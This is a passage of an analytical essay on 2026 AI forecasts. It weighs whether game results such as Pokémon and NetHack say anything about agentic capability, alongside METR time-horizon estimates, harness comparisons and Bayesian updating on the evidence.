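| Mathematics | Hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Met | Paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous, but met "in spirit" |

She concludes that AI is reaching such milestones "somewhat (30%-50%) faster" than she predicted. She presents this as a feeling rather than a calculation, and the ten tasks give it little support. Her forecasts were for the end of the year, so comparing them with the results on 13 August requires an assumption about timing. If each task not yet achieved had the same chance of being achieved every day, her probabilities would imply 3.7 successes by that date. Spreading each probability evenly over the year gives 3.0. There had been two clear successes by then, or four counting the visual novel and the mathematics paper.

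The Pokémon forecast fits the same pattern. Assuming a constant daily rate, an 80% chance of success by the end of December implies a median date in mid-June, and Anthropic announced Fable 5's win on 9 June. The Olympiad takes place in July, so that success couldn't have come much earlier or later. Cotra's impression would be easier to defend if she had expected AI to complete most of the tasks late in the year.

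The scoring may also be biased toward finding fast progress. Cotra reviewed the list after a run of news about AI proving theorems, and she delegated much of the work to Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable counted tasks as done more readily than Sol. For example, Fable judged that an AI had probably already organised a children's party without anyone documenting it. Sol disagreed, and Cotra leaned toward Sol's view. A single percentage also hides wide variation between areas. Cotra found mathematics well ahead of her predictions, games a bit ahead, and logistics and video roughly on track.

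Other evidence favours faster progress. By early March, Cotra already thought her forecast for METR's time horizon, a median of 24 hours by the end of the year, was clearly too low. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviewed 18 months of predictions and found that most people had underestimated progress, especially superforecasters (people with the best records on geopolitical questions) and the general public. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months. But Cotra's forecasts for 2025 had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark, so forecasts can err in either direction.

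In January she had also given probabilities for much larger events by the end of 2026. She gave a 10% chance of near-full automation of AI research, meaning that the leading company could dismiss its whole technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its pace. She gave a 0.5% chance of an unrecoverable loss of control over AI systems. She doesn't think early success on the smaller tasks should mechanically raise these numbers, for two reasons.

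Several people whose views she respects had told her in January that her predictions were probably too bullish. If they were right about the larger events, some better-than-expected results on the smaller tasks may only offset forecasts that started out too optimistic. She also chose the smaller tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI. Her results fit this explanation fairly well. Models did best on Olympiad problems, which have definite answers, and no better than she expected at organising parties and weddings, where an agent must deal with guests and suppliers who change their minds.

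## Whether game results predict agentic work

Claude kept getting lost in Pokémon Red in 2025, and some people drew conclusions from this about much more than games. Their argument is roughly this.

1. A game that children finish requires only general competence, such as planning, remembering and noticing when something isn't working.
2. Language models fail at such games unless someone gives them a great deal of help.
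3. So the models lack general agency, meaning the ability to pursue a goal through a long series of actions.
4. So the agents that companies build on them will disappoint in the next few years.

Cole Wyeth gave a version of this argument in comments on LessWrong that year. His examples were Pokémon, NetHack and a vending-machine business that Claude ran in an experiment. He thought a high-school student would have run the business better. He didn't count Gemini's win at Pokémon because its developer had changed the harness during the run. But he said he would put at least 75% on general AI being close if models began to act competently as agents. He accepted a time horizon beyond 8 to 16 hours on realistic software tasks as a test of this.

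*Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* (2025), by the writer Kaj Sotala, describes several models trying to slide six named pieces around a 3 × 3 board in as few moves as possible. In their answers, pieces moved diagonally or vanished, and GPT-4.5 gave a 30-move solution as the shortest when 15 moves were enough. But when Sotala first asked Claude how to solve such puzzles in general, it named a suitable algorithm and then wrote a program that found the 15-move solution. He concluded that models often don't apply what they know to situations that differ from their training.

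Sotala said that later models solving these puzzles would be "zero evidence" against him, since a company could easily train a model on them. He would change his mind if generalisation began to improve with model size as quickly as it once did. He was about 70% confident that reasoning models wouldn't change his conclusion. After a discussion in the comments, he tried to imagine how they might, realised that a model could learn to check its work for contradictions, and lowered his confidence to at most 30%.

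### What happened to the premises

The premise about children overlooks that a ten-year-old has good eyesight and years of practice at finding the way around buildings. A model may fail at the game because it lacks these, yet still plan well. For this reason, one person who replied to Wyeth asked him for a test that didn't depend on vision.

Another commenter thought Pokémon was a poor test even when a model wins. Players can't lose progress such as badges or victories over gym leaders, and the plot already divides the long task into separate challenges. Real projects are seldom divided up in advance, so finishing Pokémon is little evidence of whether an agent could divide up a project itself.

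The premise that models need heavy help, reasonable in 2025, is now out of date. Claude Fable 5 has finished FireRed from screenshots, according to Anthropic, and GPT-6 Astra has won NetHack. A participant in the debate with Wyeth had predicted something like this. He thought Claude's play was impressive for a model not trained on such tasks, and he expected companies to start training on them soon. He said he would expect general AI to take longer if models were still below a child's level at games by the end of 2025. He excluded Pokémon from this test because developers had by then tuned their harnesses to it.

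His condition probably held for unfamiliar games at that date, because the best score on ARC-AGI-3 was about 0.5% in March 2026. By September, Astra had reached 62.7% with the simpler of two harnesses. Anyone who had become more sceptical for that reason would have had to reconsider within the year.

Sotala's position is harder to test because he had already ruled out success on his sliding puzzle as evidence against it. Commenters soon reported that o1, o3 and o4-mini solved the puzzle, at least two of them by writing a search program. The private games in ARC-AGI-3 are a fairer test because nobody could train a model on those exact games. The scores count against his expectation that models would keep failing on new problems, but they don't refute it, because a company could have trained its model on similar games. Sotala also predicted that reasoning models would improve mainly where answers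 are easy to check, and that prediction has held up better.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

Whether Wyeth's condition has been met depends on what METR measures. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon, and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR now measures it.

1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. Some tasks have only an estimated length.
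2. An agent attempts each task six times, and a program scores most of the results.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

P = 1 / (1 + e^(β(log₂ t − log₂ h))),

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β says how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's original tasks, β averaged roughly 0.6, so each doubling of length multiplied the odds of failure by about 1.8. The table applies that slope to a model with a horizon of 12 hours.

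| Time a skilled person needs | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 99% |
| 1 hour | 90% |
| 2 hours 25 minutes | 80% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 26 hours | 34% |

The 80% horizon is therefore about a fifth of the 50% horizon, which matches the ratio in the early version of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The top row is much less certain. If agents failed at a constant rate per minute, as Ord first proposed, the same model would have a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes instead of 4. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

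A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 12 hours. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent with that horizon doesn't have an even chance on every 12-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the task, so METR compares the agent to a freelancer or a new hire, not to someone who knows the project.

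METR wouldn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. Getting through Cinnabar Mansion is somewhat like this, but walking across a map is hardly like it at all.

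Horizon estimates for the newest models are rough. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's task collection has few very long tasks, and in May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this collection. A commenter defending METR's work in a reply to the critical post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* agrees that Opus 4.6 is already beyond what the collection can measure accurately.

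*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical study from October 2026, fits a model from exam design that gives each AI an ability score. Those scores match the logarithm of METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), so the ranking of the models looks reliable. The conversion from ability to human hours becomes doubtful beyond about a day. According to the study, it is difficult to extend the measure past the longest current tasks, which take about 30 hours.

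METR's update of 20 November 2026 adds tasks that would take people far longer, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also finds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure", a phrase from the post's full title.

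### Twelve hours of software and one cave

METR published its estimate for Opus 4.6 on 20 February 2026, the same month the model began the Pokémon run in which it reached Victory Road and then stayed there for months. If both results measure general agency, at least one must be misleading.

The game's length explains part of the conflict. People usually need about 26 hours to finish it, and a model with a 12-hour horizon would complete only about a third of software tasks that long. But Opus 4.6 had already done most of the game when it got stuck in a single cave. If the cave takes a person an hour, the curve predicts success 90% of the time. The model also had months to keep trying, while METR's runs have limits on time and tokens.

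Vision is one likely cause, because METR's tasks consist of text and code. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons on nine existing benchmarks. Software, mathematics and science questions all gave horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more. Horizons for computer use, in which an agent operates websites and desktop programs, were 40 to 100 times shorter. If that ratio still held in 2026, a model with a 12-hour horizon in software would have had a horizon of 7 to 18 minutes in computer use, far too short for an hour-long cave puzzle with floor switches.

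The ratio is old and may well have narrowed. It also depends heavily on OSWorld, a collection of short desktop tasks. METR had only overall scores for OSWorld, so it had to assume the slope of the curve. *Where's my ten minute AGI*, another post from when models were weaker, reports that people completed about 73% of the tasks, with a median time of 112 seconds, while the best systems completed a little over 40%.

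Poor vision doesn't fully explain the short horizons in computer use, though. OSWorld traces 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, but models did about as badly on WebArena, which gives them the structure of each web page as text. Similarly, seeing the switches in Victory Road didn't make the puzzles easy for Opus 4.7.

Feedback probably matters too. A programmer who makes a mistake often gets an error message or a failed test within seconds, while a boulder on the wrong tile produces no message. Quick checks also help during training, because a company can automatically reward a model when its code passes the tests. Results on METR's new tasks suggest that models have improved much less where no such check exists. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by models useful, and that models scored philosophical arguments less well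 than people did.

Practice with code is a third candidate, but a crude one, because a task evidently isn't easy just because it involves code. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents succeed on 79% of tasks that involve monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involve writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

The mismatch weakens the sceptical argument at its third step. Someone who watched Opus 4.6 push boulders in March 2026 and inferred that it couldn't complete a long software task would have been wrong. The mismatch weakens the opposite inference just as much, because a model with a 12-hour horizon in software couldn't get out of a cave that children get out of. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) notes that horizons do not measure "reliable long-horizon autonomy in general". For a particular job, it is more useful to ask whether the work is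 on a screen or in text, and how soon a mistake becomes visible.

Wyeth, by contrast, thought METR's comparison fitted a pattern in which models improve more slowly the more agency a task requires. He pointed to Tesla's self-driving system, whose horizon doubled only about every 20 months. Computer-use tasks don't fit that pattern, because they also require agency and models were improving on them at a similar rate to software tasks, though about two years behind. Driving is therefore the only slow case among the domains METR compared, and it differs from office work in many other ways. METR warns that it had few domains with short horizons, so it can't say whether such domains usually catch up.

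### Different harnesses, similar horizons

In Pokémon, the harness often determined how far a model got, and the same might be true of METR's results. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* claims that METR misses much of the recent progress because it tests models in a harness almost certainly worse than Claude Code and Codex, the programs that programmers actually use.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares results from Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex with results from METR's own two harnesses. One harness, ReAct, simply alternates between acting and observing. In the other, Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice, several propose actions, and others rate the proposals before the agent acts.

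Neither commercial harness did significantly better than the one it was compared with. Across many resamples of the data, Claude Code beat ReAct 50.7% of the time, and Codex beat Triframe 14.5% of the time. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result. Some failures came from habits that suit work with a person present. GPT-5 in Codex would end by offering further help when there was no user, and Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once submitted a poor solution after completing a four-step plan, because it had noticed the problem only at the last step.

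The result covers only two models and doesn't rule out a moderate gain. Claude Code added 9.5 points to Opus 4.5's score on SWE-bench Pro. With METR's usual slope, a gain of that size near a 50% success rate would correspond to a time horizon about 1.6 times as long, which would be easy to miss in data this noisy.

It also doesn't conflict with the evidence from Pokémon. All four harnesses are general, and none contains anything like a map of the task or an agent for its hardest puzzle. A software agent already receives its world as text and can write its own tools, so it needs less of what the Pokémon harnesses supplied. METR's time horizons are therefore more comparable to the game results with light help than to those with heavy help.

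### Success half the time

The 80% horizon is a better guide than the 50% horizon to whether an agent can work without supervision. The most useful recent figures come from OpenAI, which estimates how often agents complete its researchers' real tasks without help. The first two rows of the table give its estimates for 2026. The other rows come from fitting the kind of curve METR uses to those two points, taking the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale.

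| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

By this rough calculation, the 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months while the 80% horizon hardly changed. The individual figures in the lower rows are unreliable, because a curve fitted to only two points will match them perfectly even if it is the wrong curve, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data. The pattern is still plausible, since agents may be learning to do some of the hard tasks without becoming much less likely to fail the easy ones.

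Opus 4.6 met the lower end of Wyeth's condition in February by METR's measure, but OpenAI's measure still put agents well short of eight hours in October. Wyeth specified realistic tasks, so OpenAI's figures fit his wording better, and they give him no reason yet to change his mind.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using the same kind of company data, that benchmarks badly overstate what agents can do in real work. He adds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart predicted. The table supports this at 80%. At 50%, however, the implied horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than the four months usually quoted for METR's tasks. By that measure, real work looks like another domain where the horizon is shorter but grows at a similar rate.

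METR had warned that its tasks are self-contained and well specified, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks. They also did worse when people judged all of their work than when a test scored it.

### How far to move on a game result

A forecaster can judge how much a game result should change their confidence in a claim about agents by estimating how likely the result would be if the claim were true and if it were false. They then divide the first probability by the second and multiply their starting odds by that ratio. Suppose they start with a 40% chance, or odds of 2 to 3, that by the end of 2028 agents will complete at least 80% of day-long office tasks that nobody has prepared for them.

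The likelihoods below are illustrative judgements about models tested in late 2026. Heavy help means a harness like Jev's, and light help means screenshots and the model's own notes.

| Test | Chance of success if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Ratio | Forecast after success | Forecast after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known game, heavy help | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 41% | 25% |
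| Known game, light help | 80% | 50% | 1.6 | 52% | 21% |
| Unfamiliar games, at a human pace | 70% | 25% | 2.8 | 65% | 21% |

Completing the game with heavy help moves the forecast by one point, because a good enough harness can get almost any model through it. Results on unfamiliar games matter most because neither a walkthrough nor an engineer can supply the answer in advance. A reader who suspects that companies train on similar games would raise the 25%, and at 50% the ratio falls to 1.4.

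The table assumes that the forecaster knows about every attempt. Suppose instead that a company made three independent attempts with light help and would announce only a success. The chance of an announcement is then 99% if the claim is true and 88% if it is false, so an announcement raises the forecast from 40% to only 43%. Anthropic has not said how many attempts were behind its FireRed run, so the result loses most of its value as evidence.

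The sceptics of 2025 gave too little weight to timing. A failure in early 2025 was likely whether or not agents would be good by the end of 2028, because the models had more than three years left to improve. Assuming, say, a 90% chance of early failure if agents would be good by then and a 97% chance if they would not, Claude's troubles in Mt. Moon should have lowered the forecast probability of good agents from 40% to 38%.

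Multiplying the three ratios for success would take the forecast to 76%, which is too high because the same improvements in a model help it in all three tests. After the first success, the second and third are less surprising. A forecaster who already knows how often OpenAI's agents complete real research tasks should also change the forecast less after any game result than the table suggests, since those figures are much more direct evidence about the claim.
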